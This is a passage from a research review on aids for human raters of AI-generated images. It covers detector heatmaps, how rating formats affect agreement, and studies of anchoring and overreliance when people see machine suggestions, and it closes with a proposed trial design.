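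A dark region on either map may still contain a fault. On a prediction map, a fault stays dark if the localizer tends to miss faults of that type, such as the physics errors discussed earlier. On an attribution map, a fault can stay dark even when the detector responds to it strongly. For example, if an image contains two six-fingered hands, either may be enough to produce a high score. Masking one hand might lower the score only from 0.99 to 0.98, while masking both would lower it to 0.30. A map made by masking one patch at a time would therefore assign almost no importance to either hand.

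Some maps are dark because the detector missed the fake. Kuturin and colleagues tested maps on 200 photos in which an AI tool had edited one region, and their detector flagged only 75 of them. RISE, a well-known masking method, returned a map for all 200, but only 5 of those maps had any area that counted as evidence of AI generation. On the other 195, a rater would have seen nothing to check, even though each photo contained an edit.

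A map can also be blank or dark for more mundane reasons. Another method returned a blank map for every image because it was incompatible with the detector's software. The detector's main image model also received only the central square of each photo, which leaves out a third of a photo in the common 3:2 format. If an interface stretched the map over the whole photo, areas that this model had never processed would appear dark.

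Rescaling can create the opposite problem. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, rescale some of their maps with this formula:

displayed value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

When each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its highest value becomes 1, even if blanking out that spot changed the score by only 0.001. A clean image can therefore have a patch as bright as the one on a six-fingered hand. If the original values run from −0.2 to 0.6, an area with no influence appears at 0.25, and the darkest areas are the ones that pushed the score towards "real". A fixed scale would be safer for raters because brightness would then mean the same thing on every image.

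### Whether attribution maps show what moved the detector

Kuturin and colleagues tested this by blurring the areas each map ranked highest and measuring how far the detector's score fell. A map passed if it produced a reliably larger fall than a map of random noise did. They also tested two maps made without using the detector, one with a bright blob in the centre and one that traced the edges in the photo.

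Twelve of the 17 maps passed on the edited photos. Of the five that failed, two did not use the detector and three were related to Grad-CAM. Only eight maps passed on 60 fully generated images. None passed with an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photos as real. A method that is informative with one detector can therefore be useless with another.

A map could pass without highlighting the edited region. The last column below measures how well each map picked out that region, with 1 as a perfect score.

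| Map | Extra fall in score compared with random | Match with the edited region |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0.170 |
| Centre blob | 0.037 (not reliable) | 0.462 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 (not reliable) | 0.183 |
| Occlusion (masking) | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Pooling decomposition | 0.045 | 0.138 |
| Combined region map | 0.155 | 0.466 |

Pooling decomposition identified areas that influenced the detector but matched the edits less well than random noise did. The centre blob was almost the best at finding edits, simply because many of them were near the middle of the photo. The reference regions are imperfect, though, because the editing tools often changed pixels outside the region they were meant to change. In a test on the earlier detector, the researchers filled the deleted areas with a flat colour instead of blurring them, and the advantage of their region-based maps became a disadvantage.

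Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained the same type of model ten times and found that its Grad-CAM maps for an image stayed similar, with average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Maps from different types of model agreed only weakly, even when the models predicted people's ratings about equally well. With masking, the correlations between types were mostly near zero. Replacing one detector with an equally accurate one could therefore send raters to different parts of the same image.

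### Whether people and detectors pick the same regions

*Human vs. AI* (Moeßner and Adel, 2024) compared the image areas that influenced people's judgments with a detector's scores for the same areas. Each of 200 participants saw 60 images from a set of 120 photos and generated images. They judged whether each image was real and, if a particular area had influenced them, selected it on a 3 × 3 grid. The researchers then added up the detector's finer grid of scores within the same nine cells. The correlation between people's choices and the detector's scores was 0.20 for areas that suggested "AI-generated" and 0.23 for areas that suggested "real". Neither correlation was statistically significant (p = 0.39 and 0.43).

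The overlap was weak, but the lack of significance doesn't show that there was none. Moeßner and Adel calculated a separate correlation for each image, and with only nine cells per image, a correlation must be about 0.7 to be significant. Tests this strict could easily miss a small but consistent overlap across 120 images.

They had shrunk the images from one generator, SDXL, to match the others. The detector recognised 90% of these images at their original size but only 12.5% after shrinking. The participants, who saw the shrunken versions, recognised about 87%. Shrinking had removed most of what the detector relied on but left the clues that people used. *On the Detection of Digital Face Manipulation* (2019) reports a similar difference for altered faces. Ten people who marked suspicious regions focused on large artifacts and strange lighting, and missed the subtle traces that the detector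 picked up.

Poletti and colleagues looked for the attribution method that best matches what people notice. They told 100 participants that 52 images were fake and asked them to click one or two points in each image that showed it was fake, and to explain why. The researchers drew a circle around every click and combined the circles into maps, much as Liang and colleagues did with their raters' marks. They compared these maps with the output of 16 attribution methods applied to four detectors.

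How closely the attribution maps matched people's marks depended on the method, the detector and the image. The match was worse for images from DALL-E 2, which had the most obvious faults, and better for Midjourney's more realistic ones. If that pattern holds more widely, the maps would be least like people's marks on the images where raters have the most to mark. The match was also better on images without people. In images with people, participants clicked mostly on faces and hands.

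Poletti and colleagues also made separate maps for the different reasons that participants gave. They compared maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with the same pattern. The best scores were 0.38 for errors in shape and anatomy, 0.25 for impossible physics and 0.22 for nonsense text. When they pooled all the comments about realism, the best score was 0.46.

A map can score 0.46 without giving the rater any guidance. If people's marks cover a share f of the image at equal strength, a map that is equally bright everywhere has a cosine similarity of √f with them, so it would score 0.46 when the marks cover 21% of the image. The published scores are also the best from many combinations of method and detector, so some probably benefited from luck.

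Poletti and colleagues didn't test whether seeing the maps helped anyone, and neither did Kuturin and colleagues.

### When maps have helped people

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of people who used attribution maps, which she calls saliency maps. Forty-seven compared people's performance with and without a map. Of these, 55.3% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70.2% found no effect in at least one, and 29.8% found that maps made performance worse in at least one. These percentages don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

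How much heatmaps helped depended heavily on the task. They helped most when people were judging the model, for instance checking whether a classifier relied on something irrelevant in the background. They usually helped more when the model was wrong than when it was right, because they could show that it was using the wrong part of the image.

When people were judging the image itself, maps rarely helped, and the benefits came mainly when the model was right. Maps didn't help people name everyday objects, which they could already do, or distinguish similar bird species. In a medical study, maps improved doctors' diagnoses when the disease was present but also led them to diagnose it in patients who didn't have it. In a chess study, one kind of map helped experienced players choose moves, while two others led them to choose worse moves by highlighting too many or too few squares.

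Müller's explanation is that a map shows where to look but not what to conclude. It should therefore help most when the hard part is finding something. Studies in which people searched for a target would have tested this best, but she had to leave them out because they didn't separate the effect of the map from that of the model's verdict. Older research on visual inspection supports her explanation. Correct highlights consistently helped people find targets, while wrong ones led them to miss targets and report targets that weren't there. In a recent quality-control experiment with simulated AI, people did worse with misplaced highlights than with none.

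### What should carry over to artifact rating

Finding a sixth finger is more like product inspection than bird classification, because most raters can see what is wrong with the hand once they look at it. The disappointing classification results are therefore a poor guide to how well an accurate prediction map would work, and the inspection research is a better one. Developers also shouldn't rely on Müller's finding that distorting a map often made little difference, because it came largely from tasks in which location hardly mattered. In artifact rating, a misplaced patch could make raters miss the fault or report one that isn't there.

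A heatmap's effect on raters of generated images should also depend on whether the model is right, since this was true in both the studies of image judgements and the inspection research. (A later section covers how far raters neglect unmarked areas.) Attribution maps from AI-image detectors are a poor choice of artifact aid, because the weak match between people and detectors should apply to them too. That weak match is not a reason to avoid localizers trained on people's marks.

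Heatmaps will probably help less with faults that are hard to recognise even once found. A patch over a shadow doesn't show that the shadow wrongly points towards the lamp. In the studies Müller reviewed, maps worked better when they came with information about what the model had recognised in the highlighted area, although researchers often designed these comparisons to show off a new method. For artifact rating, the equivalent would be a short note beside the patch, such as "shadow points the wrong way".

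Even with a perfect map, the rater must decide how serious the fault is. In another study in the review, people estimated ages from photos of faces, and maps didn't make them more accurate. Müller suggests that they already knew where to look but not how to turn wrinkles into an age. Similarly, a rater who has found the sixth finger still has to turn it into a score from 1 to 5. The brightness of the patch reflects how many people would mark the finger, so it doesn't help the rater judge how much the finger spoils the picture.

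## Whether aids move ratings toward prompt fidelity

Suppose raters give the mug image an average of 4 out of 5 without help and 3 with a question list. The drop shows that the list changed the ratings. Showing that raters agreed more, gave the prompt more weight, or scored more accurately would require separate data for each claim.

| Claim | What it might look like on the mug image | Data needed |
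|---|---|---|
| Ratings change | The average falls from 4 to 3 | Ratings of the same images with and without the aid, from comparable raters |
| Raters agree more | Scores of 2, 4 and 5 become 3, 3 and 4 | Several raters per image in both conditions, and the same calculation of agreement |
| Fidelity counts for more against appearance | More raters prefer a drab picture that matches the prompt | An overall judgement, plus separate measures of fidelity and appearance |
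| Ratings become more accurate | More raters notice that the hand is reaching for the wrong mug | Correct answers that someone established without the aid |

These effects don't always occur together. Agreement can rise while accuracy falls if raters copy an aid's mistakes. An artifact heatmap could make ratings more accurate but also move them away from prompt fidelity, because a rater who now sees the sixth finger may base the overall score on the hand and hardly consider the orange mug.

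The claim about weight also depends on the instructions. Appearance is a legitimate part of an overall preference rating, but it should not affect the score when the instructions ask only about fidelity. In that case, researchers need to measure how much it affects the score anyway.

Most of the evidence below comes from people who rated generated images, but it mainly concerns rating formats, not machine aids. One experiment used machine-made marks, but in translation.

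### The same images in four rating formats

For *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024), Wiles, Zhang and colleagues collected about 108,000 answers from 40 raters, who spent 2,675 hours on the work. Imagen, Muse, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated the images. Half of the 2,000 prompts came from existing collections, and the other half tested particular skills, such as counting.

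In the Likert format, raters scored the image's consistency with the prompt from 1 to 5. In the word format, they clicked the prompt words that the image did not match. In the question format, they answered questions that a language model wrote using the DSG method. In the side-by-side format, they chose which of two images was more consistent with the prompt. They could answer "unsure" in every format.

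Only the question format showed raters any machine output, and that output did not include machine answers. The table covers the prompts from existing collections, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Alpha: Likert | Alpha: words | Alpha: questions | Score: Likert | Score: words | Score: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
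| Muse | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| SDXL | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

On these prompts, the question list raised agreement over Likert scores for two generators and lowered it for the other two. Its advantage was clearer on the skill prompts, where alpha was 0.70 to 0.75 with question lists, 0.67 to 0.72 with word marks and 0.56 to 0.59 with Likert scores. Over both sets, word marks gave higher agreement than Likert scores in seven of eight comparisons, and question lists did so in six.

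One reason is that raters can notice the same error and still disagree about how much it matters. For "The raccoon holds the cat", three raters gave the same imperfect image a 2, a 3 and a 4. A rater asked only whether the raccoon is holding the cat doesn't need to decide how many points to deduct. A total of many small answers also tends to vary less by chance than a single score, even if raters take no more care over each answer.

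Higher agreement didn't make the scores much better at predicting which image raters would choose side by side. On prompts that Wiles and colleagues selected because raters mostly agreed about them, Likert scores predicted 71.3% of the choices, word marks 70.9% and question lists 71.8%. The choices are opinions rather than independently correct answers, and raters agreed only moderately on them (alphas between 0.39 and 0.60 on the full prompt sets), so even a perfect measure of fidelity would have failed to predict some of them.

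### Why the ranking changed

On the prompts from existing collections, Imagen had the lowest average Likert score, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last by a wide margin with the question list. The difference between these two generators was statistically significant with both methods. Word marks gave the same order as Likert scores, and side-by-side choices gave the same order as the question list.

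Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better under Likert, even though it is the oldest of the four generators and Wiles and colleagues describe its images as lower in quality. If appearance had swayed the Likert scores, the generator with the better-looking images should have gained instead. This result is evidence against the idea that the question list shifted raters' attention from appearance to the prompt.

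The "unsure" answers suggest another explanation. In the Likert format, raters were meant to choose "unsure" when the prompt was unclear. Every generator had the same prompts, so the rates should have been similar. Instead, raters were unsure 20% of the time for Imagen, 18% for Muse, 10% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4% for SDXL. The gap was even wider with word marks, at 44% for Imagen and 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the question list, the rates for all four generators were between 31% and 37%.

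Different people may have rated different generators, or the same people may have changed their standards between batches. If Imagen's raters were stricter, they would have given it lower Likert and word scores for images of the same quality. A side-by-side choice avoids this problem because one person judges both images, and those choices favoured Imagen. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results better than a shift in ratings toward prompt fidelity does.

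The reversal also didn't hold generally. On the skill prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 came last in all three scoring formats. On the combined set of prompts with good agreement, Imagen ranked above it in all four formats.

Even with perfectly consistent raters, the formats could rank images differently because they measure different things. The mug image passes seven of nine questions, for a score of 0.78. A Likert rater who sees the same errors might give it a 2 because they think reaching for the left mug was the main point of the prompt. The question list replaces that rater's judgment of what matters with a count of questions passed, without changing what the rater notices or values.

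Machine-written questions can also make the ratings worse. In one example with a negated prompt, the list asked whether there were cars instead of whether there were none. Raters' word marks gave all four generators' images a perfect score, and the Likert scores were 1 for three images and 0.87 for the fourth. Scores from the question list were only 0.5 for three images and 0.67 for one. The list penalised images for following the prompt, which could happen even if careful raters all gave the same answers.

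One example suggests that a question list could keep appearance out of a fidelity score. For the prompt "A giraffe stands in the field", two Likert raters gave a matching image a 5 and the third gave it a 4. Wiles and colleagues think the third rater may have marked it down because it was in shades of grey. A question list for this prompt would have no item about colour. However, the example rests on one rater's score, and the reason for that score is a guess.

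Researchers could run a better test using the existing ratings. Other people could score the same images for appearance alone, and researchers could then compare images with identical answers to the question list. If the better-looking images had higher Likert scores, appearance would be affecting those scores without affecting the answers to the question list.

### Formats that changed how raters marked faults

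Eldesokey and colleagues used the same six raters in every condition of their 2026 experiments, which avoids comparing stricter raters with more lenient ones. All six had postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning. Each experiment used 30 prompts and three generators.

| What raters judged | Format | Alpha (95% interval) | Images with wide disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 (0.27 to 0.50) | 62.2% |
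| Artifacts | Brush | 0.82 (0.56 to 0.89) | 0% |
| Lettering | One yes/no answer | 0.63 (0.47 to 0.75) | 28.75% |
| Lettering | Likert score | 0.81 (0.71 to 0.86) | 18.75% |
| Lettering | Word by word | 0.89 (0.79 to 0.94) | 3.9% |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | Yes/no or "unsure", without references | 0.47 (0.25 to 0.68) | Not reported |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | The same, with reference images | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.66) | Not reported |

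For lettering, most of the rise in agreement came from replacing yes/no answers with a graded score. The further gain from marking individual words is uncertain because the intervals overlap. When Eldesokey and colleagues calculated agreement over individual words and gaps instead of whole-image scores, the same marks gave an alpha of 0.96. Two formats can therefore appear to differ in reliability because researchers calculated alpha over different units.

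The team began with 20 prompts per skill and increased the number to 30 because the results hadn't settled. They note that the larger sample clearly separated the intervals. Extending an experiment after looking at its results makes it more likely to find a difference that is due to chance, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a fixed sample size. The gap for artifacts is large enough that it would probably remain.

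The fall in wide disagreement to 0% is much less impressive, because most artifacts are too small for two raters' painted areas to differ by 40% of the image, the threshold for wide disagreement. That threshold is 80 to 200 times the average area that raters painted in the same team's main evaluation.

Few faults cover nearly half a picture, though the areas in the brush experiment may have been larger because its prompts were likely to produce artifacts. If one rater painted the whole six-fingered hand and another painted nothing, they would disagree completely about whether there was a fault. But they would differ by only 5% of the image, which would not count as wide disagreement. The 0% probably results mostly from this way of scoring.

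Small areas don't raise alpha in the same way, because alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and both shrink when the areas are small. But a few large faults can dominate alpha. For example, two raters might paint 10% and 9% of one image, while on each of nine other images one rater paints 0.5% and the other paints nothing. If the calculation squares the differences, alpha is 0.98, even though the raters disagree about whether nine of the ten images have any fault.

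The brush may still improve judgement by making people inspect each part of the picture. In examples from Eldesokey and colleagues, raters' marks overlap strongly on clear defects and less on things like reflections. Measuring this overlap for every image would be a better test than comparing the total marked areas.

### People's marks and machine marks

In these experiments, raters painted the artifacts and marked the wrong words themselves. An aid that supplies the marks may not provide the same benefit, because raters can accept its marks after a glance, as they can with machine answers.

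The reference images are closer to a machine aid because software found them. They sharply reduced "unsure" answers, as described earlier, but unlike a VLM's "yes" or a highlighted word, they gave raters information to judge with and didn't suggest an answer.

Some researchers now collect ratings with more machine input. In *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the objects that each image should contain, and other software divided the image into segments. Raters ticked missing or faulty objects and segments with visible flaws. They also separately scored prompt relevance, aesthetic quality, coherence and artifacts.

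Separate scores are useful for studying how much weight raters give to prompt fidelity. For images made from text alone, GPT-Image-1 and Qwen-Image both scored 0.92 on aesthetics, but GPT-Image-1 scored 0.90 on relevance and Qwen-Image 0.82. However, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues calculated the overall score by averaging the four scores, so relevance counts for a quarter of it regardless of what the raters cared about most. They also had no group that worked without the object list and segments, so their data can't show what these aids changed.

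Studies of heatmaps often test only whether the map matches people's choices. In *Refining Visual Artifacts in Diffusion Models via Explainable AI-based Flaw Activation Maps* (2025), 15 people selected the three most unnatural squares in a grid over each generated face. On average, 87% of their choices were among the three squares the map marked most strongly. This is encouraging evidence that the map is accurate on faces, but the study didn't compare ratings made with and without it.

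A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned people to rate generated images with or without machine answers or heatmaps. One may exist, but for now the closest comparison comes from another task.

### Evidence from translation

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, compared human ratings of English-to-German translations made with and without machine error marks. Raters marked the errors in a short passage and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. In the aided version, GPT-4 had already marked suspected errors, and the raters could remove, change or add marks before scoring.

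The aid raised the number of marked errors per passage from 0.45 to 1.63, close to the 1.51 that GPT-4 had marked by itself. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7, and the rank correlation between two raters' scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to raters seeing the same marks before they scored, so it isn't independent evidence that the scores were better.

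The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The researchers planted errors that GPT-4's marks left out. Aided raters marked 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for unaided raters. But aided raters scored the damaged translation below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unaided raters. The aided scores did correlate better with an earlier set of expert judgements.

A translation can read smoothly but have the wrong meaning, much as an attractive image can fail to match the prompt. The raters gave each translation a single overall score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the aid led them to give meaning more weight relative to style.

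### A trial with image raters

A trial that could separate the four effects would randomly assign raters to one of four groups:

- The control group sees only the prompt and the image.
- Another group also sees a question list.
- Another sees the same list with machine answers.
- The last group sees an artifact heatmap but no list.

Assigning raters to separate groups is better than switching aids on and off for the same rater, because someone who has used a question list may keep checking colours and counts after it is removed. All groups should rate the same images with the same instructions. In *DynT2I-Eval*, the raters who judged fidelity received both a checklist and an instruction to ignore style. If only the aided groups received such an instruction, a difference in ratings could come from either the checklist or the instruction. The control group should also be reminded to check colours,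 counts and positions, since otherwise only the raters with the question list would get that reminder.

To measure the weight of fidelity, researchers could prepare four versions of each picture: faithful and attractive, faithful and drab, unfaithful and attractive, and unfaithful and drab. Raters would see one version of each and give an overall score, which the researchers could fit with

score = a + b × faithful + c × attractive

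where "faithful" and "attractive" are each 1 or 0. Here b is the number of points that a rater gives for matching the prompt, and c is the number for looking good. Fidelity's share of the two is b / (b + c). If b is 0.6 and c is 1.0 in the control group, the share is 0.38. If b is 1.2 and c is 0.8 with the question list, the share is 0.60, and the list has moved ratings toward fidelity. Adding versions with and without an artifact would show whether the heatmap moves them toward artifacts instead.

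Measuring accuracy requires a record of each image's faults, which careful inspectors should make without seeing the aids. Raters in every group would score each image before marking any faults they had noticed, so that the marking task would not draw the control group's attention to faults before they scored. Han and colleagues used a similar order for EvalMuse-40K, where raters gave an overall fidelity score before labelling the prompt's elements. The trial should leave the aids' mistakes uncorrected, so that the results reflect how the aids would perform in use.

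Each rater could instead score an image, see the aid and then score it again. This design needs fewer raters and shows directly which scores change. But raters may stick to a score they have already given, so the trial could underestimate the effect of showing the aid from the start.

Six raters would be too few. Suppose unaided raters notice 70% of the faults and the researchers want to detect a rise to 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a standard calculation requires about 293 judgements per group, provided that they are independent. Judgements by the same person tend to be similar, so the number has to be multiplied by

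1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With 40 judgements each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.95. That makes about 864 judgements, or 22 raters, per group. The trial would also need a varied set of images, because judgements of the same image resemble one another too.

Researchers should set these numbers before they start. Four groups of 22 people would make 3,520 judgements. At the Gecko raters' average pace of about 90 seconds per answer, that would take roughly 88 hours of rating, compared with 2,675 hours for Gecko's format comparison.

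## Anchoring and overreliance among aided raters

A rater who accepts a machine answer may have checked it or may not have looked at the image. The recorded answer is the same either way, so only an experiment can show how much the suggestion influenced the rater.

In the experiments below, people labelled text, checked data, judged students in webcam recordings, or searched medical images. None of the experiments involved rating generated images, and some of the results apply to that task better than others.

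### Ten answers, two of them wrong

Suppose a rater sees ten machine answers, two of them wrong, and accepts them all. Accepting the eight right answers is justified reliance, and accepting the two wrong ones is overreliance. These terms depend only on whether the accepted answer was right, so both can apply even if the rater checked all ten answers with equal care.

Anchoring is a pull towards whatever the rater saw beforehand, whether right or wrong. Measuring it requires knowing what the rater would have answered alone. Suppose a rater accepts all ten of a machine's answers, eight of which are right. Alone, the rater would have matched the machine on seven of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. The aid therefore changed two answers, correcting one and spoiling the other, and the rater gets eight out of ten with or without it. The rater overrelied twice by accepting both wrong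 answers, but the aid caused only one of these errors, since the rater would have made the other alone.

Anchoring can also occur when the rater rejects the aid's output. For example, a rater who would have given an image a 4 might give it a 3 after seeing a model suggest a 2. The rater has disagreed with the model but still moved towards its score.

Each rater in the table accepts eight of the ten answers, so the acceptance rate doesn't distinguish these cases. The questions are yes/no, so rejecting a right answer produces an error.

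| Rater | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 10 |
| B | 7 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 8 |
| C | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 6 |

In general,

acceptance rate = q × a + (1 − q) × w

where q is the share of the aid's answers that are right, a is the share of right answers the rater accepts, and w is the share of wrong answers the rater accepts. Overreliance is w, and many values of w fit the same acceptance rate. A better aid also raises the rate without any change in the rater. Someone who checks perfectly accepts 80% of the answers when 80% are right and 95% when 95% are right.

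In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Beck, Lee and colleagues had 21 students sort tweets by their stance on pandemic measures. Seven worked alone and fourteen saw labels suggested by a model. The aided students accepted 68 to 73% of the suggestions, with almost no change between two rounds, and the researchers concluded partly from this that the students had stayed critical. But the rate would have been just as steady if the students had accepted the same share of wrong suggestions in both rounds. The many corrections they made are better evidence that they read the tweets, though these don't show how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

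Accuracy on 60 expert-labelled tweets was 71% without suggestions and 91% and 83% in the two aided groups. However, 97% and 94% of the suggestions on those tweets were right, so only about two to four wrong ones could test overreliance. The suggestions were probably this accurate because the tweets came from the same expert-labelled set that the researchers used to build the model. On expert-labelled tweets held out of its training, the model was right only 68% of the time. The researchers also removed one student who had accepted almost every suggestion and spent less than a second on each. This is sensible when building a dataset, but it excludes the clearest case of deference from the results.

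### Wrong suggestions from a better aid

Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, varied the quality of the aid and reported how often people followed it when it was wrong. They recruited 54 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to sort 79 customer messages to a phone company into 21 categories. The aided workers saw the model's five most probable categories first, with bars showing its confidence in each.

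| | No aid | Weaker aid | Stronger aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Aid's top category was right | – | 44% | 59% |
| Workers chose the top category | – | 45% | 64% |
| Workers chose it when it was wrong | – | 11% | 26% |
| Workers' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |

Both groups chose the top category about as often as it was right, which Desmond and colleagues take as a sign that workers judged for themselves. By the formula, a = (0.45 − 0.56 × 0.11) / 0.44, or about 0.88, for the weaker aid, and 0.90 for the stronger one. Workers therefore accepted right suggestions almost equally often from both aids, but they accepted wrong ones more than twice as often from the stronger aid.

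The researchers suggest that the weaker aid was often confidently wrong, which may have taught workers to distrust it. The stronger aid's remaining mistakes may also have been on harder messages, which workers would have put in the same wrong category without help. The unaided group sorted the same messages, so comparing their choices with the aid's mistakes would help decide between these explanations, but the researchers don't report this comparison.

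Under either explanation, an aid's remaining mistakes may become harder for people to catch as the aid improves. This could easily happen with VLM answers about images. If a newer VLM no longer miscounts three mugs but still confuses left and right when several objects overlap, its remaining errors are the ones a hurried rater is most likely to share. The 26% figure shouldn't be applied here, because choosing among 21 categories is quite different from answering yes or no.

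### Suggestions that reshape the ratings

The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), in which 410 crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts were about Covid and vaccination, and workers chose from 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

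A majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when they worked without its suggestions, and 81 to 87% when they saw them, depending on how the interface displayed them. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't remove the effect. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the aided workers also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

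The workers anchored on the suggestions, but the experiment can't show whether they relied on them too much, because the excerpts have no independently correct themes. Unaided workers agreed only weakly, and some suggestions may have pointed out themes they had overlooked. Still, the change was large enough to alter a researcher's conclusions. Workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw suggestions.

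Showing workers GPT-4's suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, even though its output was the same. A developer who tests a VLM against ratings from people who saw that VLM's answers would likewise overestimate its performance.

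The experiment is most relevant to vague items on a question list, such as whether the mugs are elegant. Suggestions should have less influence on a rater's answer to whether there are three mugs, since the rater can count them.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a model's percentage estimate of how engaged a student in a webcam recording was, and could adjust it. The researchers first showed 33 people the model's real estimates, then showed 29 of them reversed estimates, so that 90% became 10%.

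Participants made larger corrections to the reversed estimates than to the real ones. The difference was 0.73 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the usual conventions. But a large correction doesn't rule out anchoring. If the right value is 90% and a participant moves a false 10% up to 50%, the answer is still 40 points too low. Subramanya and colleagues report how much people adjusted the estimates, not how close the results came to the true labels, so their results don't show how much anchoring remained. Everyone also saw the real estimates first, so practice may have affected the later corrections.

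A model's fidelity score could work in the same way. If the interface suggests a 5 for the mug image, a rater who notices the orange mug may lower the score to 4 and feel that they have accounted for the error, even though they would have given a 3 without the suggestion. This is a good reason not to show raters a predicted score, even if the interface shows them other aids.

### First impressions and attitudes to AI

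*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing an aid fail early makes people more careful. It had 2,784 participants, far more than the other experiments. They looked at ten tables of company emissions, each shown with a figure labeled as coming from AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. They made the first three either all correct or all incorrect, then measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong for every participant.

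The first three suggestions had no detectable effect on how people handled the rest. The researchers suggest that people may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table on its own. A few obvious mistakes in a training session therefore may not keep raters alert for the rest of the day.

People with more favourable views of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even with controls for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Only about 1,230 participants had taken the attitude survey. Attitudes also can't be assigned at random, so something else about sceptical people may explain the difference.

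Scepticism was also unusually useful in this experiment because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Accepting all seven would have scored 43%, and rejecting all seven would have scored 57%. Actual accuracy was 66 to 68%. Sceptics also rejected more right suggestions, which would cause more errors with a better aid. For example, suppose a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, while a trusting rater accepts 45% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The trusting rater would make fewer errors if the aid were right more than 60% of the time.

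| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Trusting rater's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 7, as in the experiment | 74% | 70% |
| 1 in 20 | 80% | 88% |

Selecting sceptical raters could therefore make ratings worse if the VLM is usually right. Choosing raters with a mix of attitudes seems safer, and the researchers also recommend it.

The kind of error mattered more than any experimental condition. People rejected 82% of suggestions with an error in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of suggestions that broke a rule about which figures count. Raters of generated images would probably follow a similar pattern. Most would reject a machine answer that wrongly reports a missing shelf, but fewer would reject a wrong answer that depends on whose left the prompt means.

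### Marks that change where people look

A mark on an image can influence a rater before the aid offers any answer, because it affects where the rater looks. Most of the evidence comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked how people searched images with and without such marks. AuntMinnie's *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* reports that people spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the images less completely. Drew told the site that the aid had no net benefit, because worse detection of unmarked targets roughly offset better detection of marked ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* quotes the study's conclusion that marks can create "a sense of certainty that can lead to incomplete search".

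Marks don't always shorten a search. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study of colon scans in which readers noticed growths sooner with marks but spent more time on the scans overall. Extra time may not help with unmarked areas if readers spend it on marked ones.

Later experiments with mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) are consistent with the 2012 study. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people were more likely to misidentify a mass when it lay outside the marked area. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), a wrong mark made people more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass. They had found the mass but misjudged it, so the mark may have influenced their decision as well as their search. Similarly, a rater of the mug image could notice the sixth finger, see that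 the heatmap is dark there and decide that the finger must be a shadow.

A simple calculation shows how such an aid can help in some places and harm in others:

share of faults found = r × f + (1 − r) × u

Here r is the share of faults that the heatmap flags, f is the share of flagged faults that raters find, and u is the share of unflagged faults that they find. Suppose raters find 70% of faults without a heatmap. With one, they find 90% of the flagged faults (f = 0.9) and 50% of the unflagged ones (u = 0.5).

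| Faults flagged, out of 100 | Flagged faults found | Unflagged faults found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| 50 | 45 | 25 | 70 |
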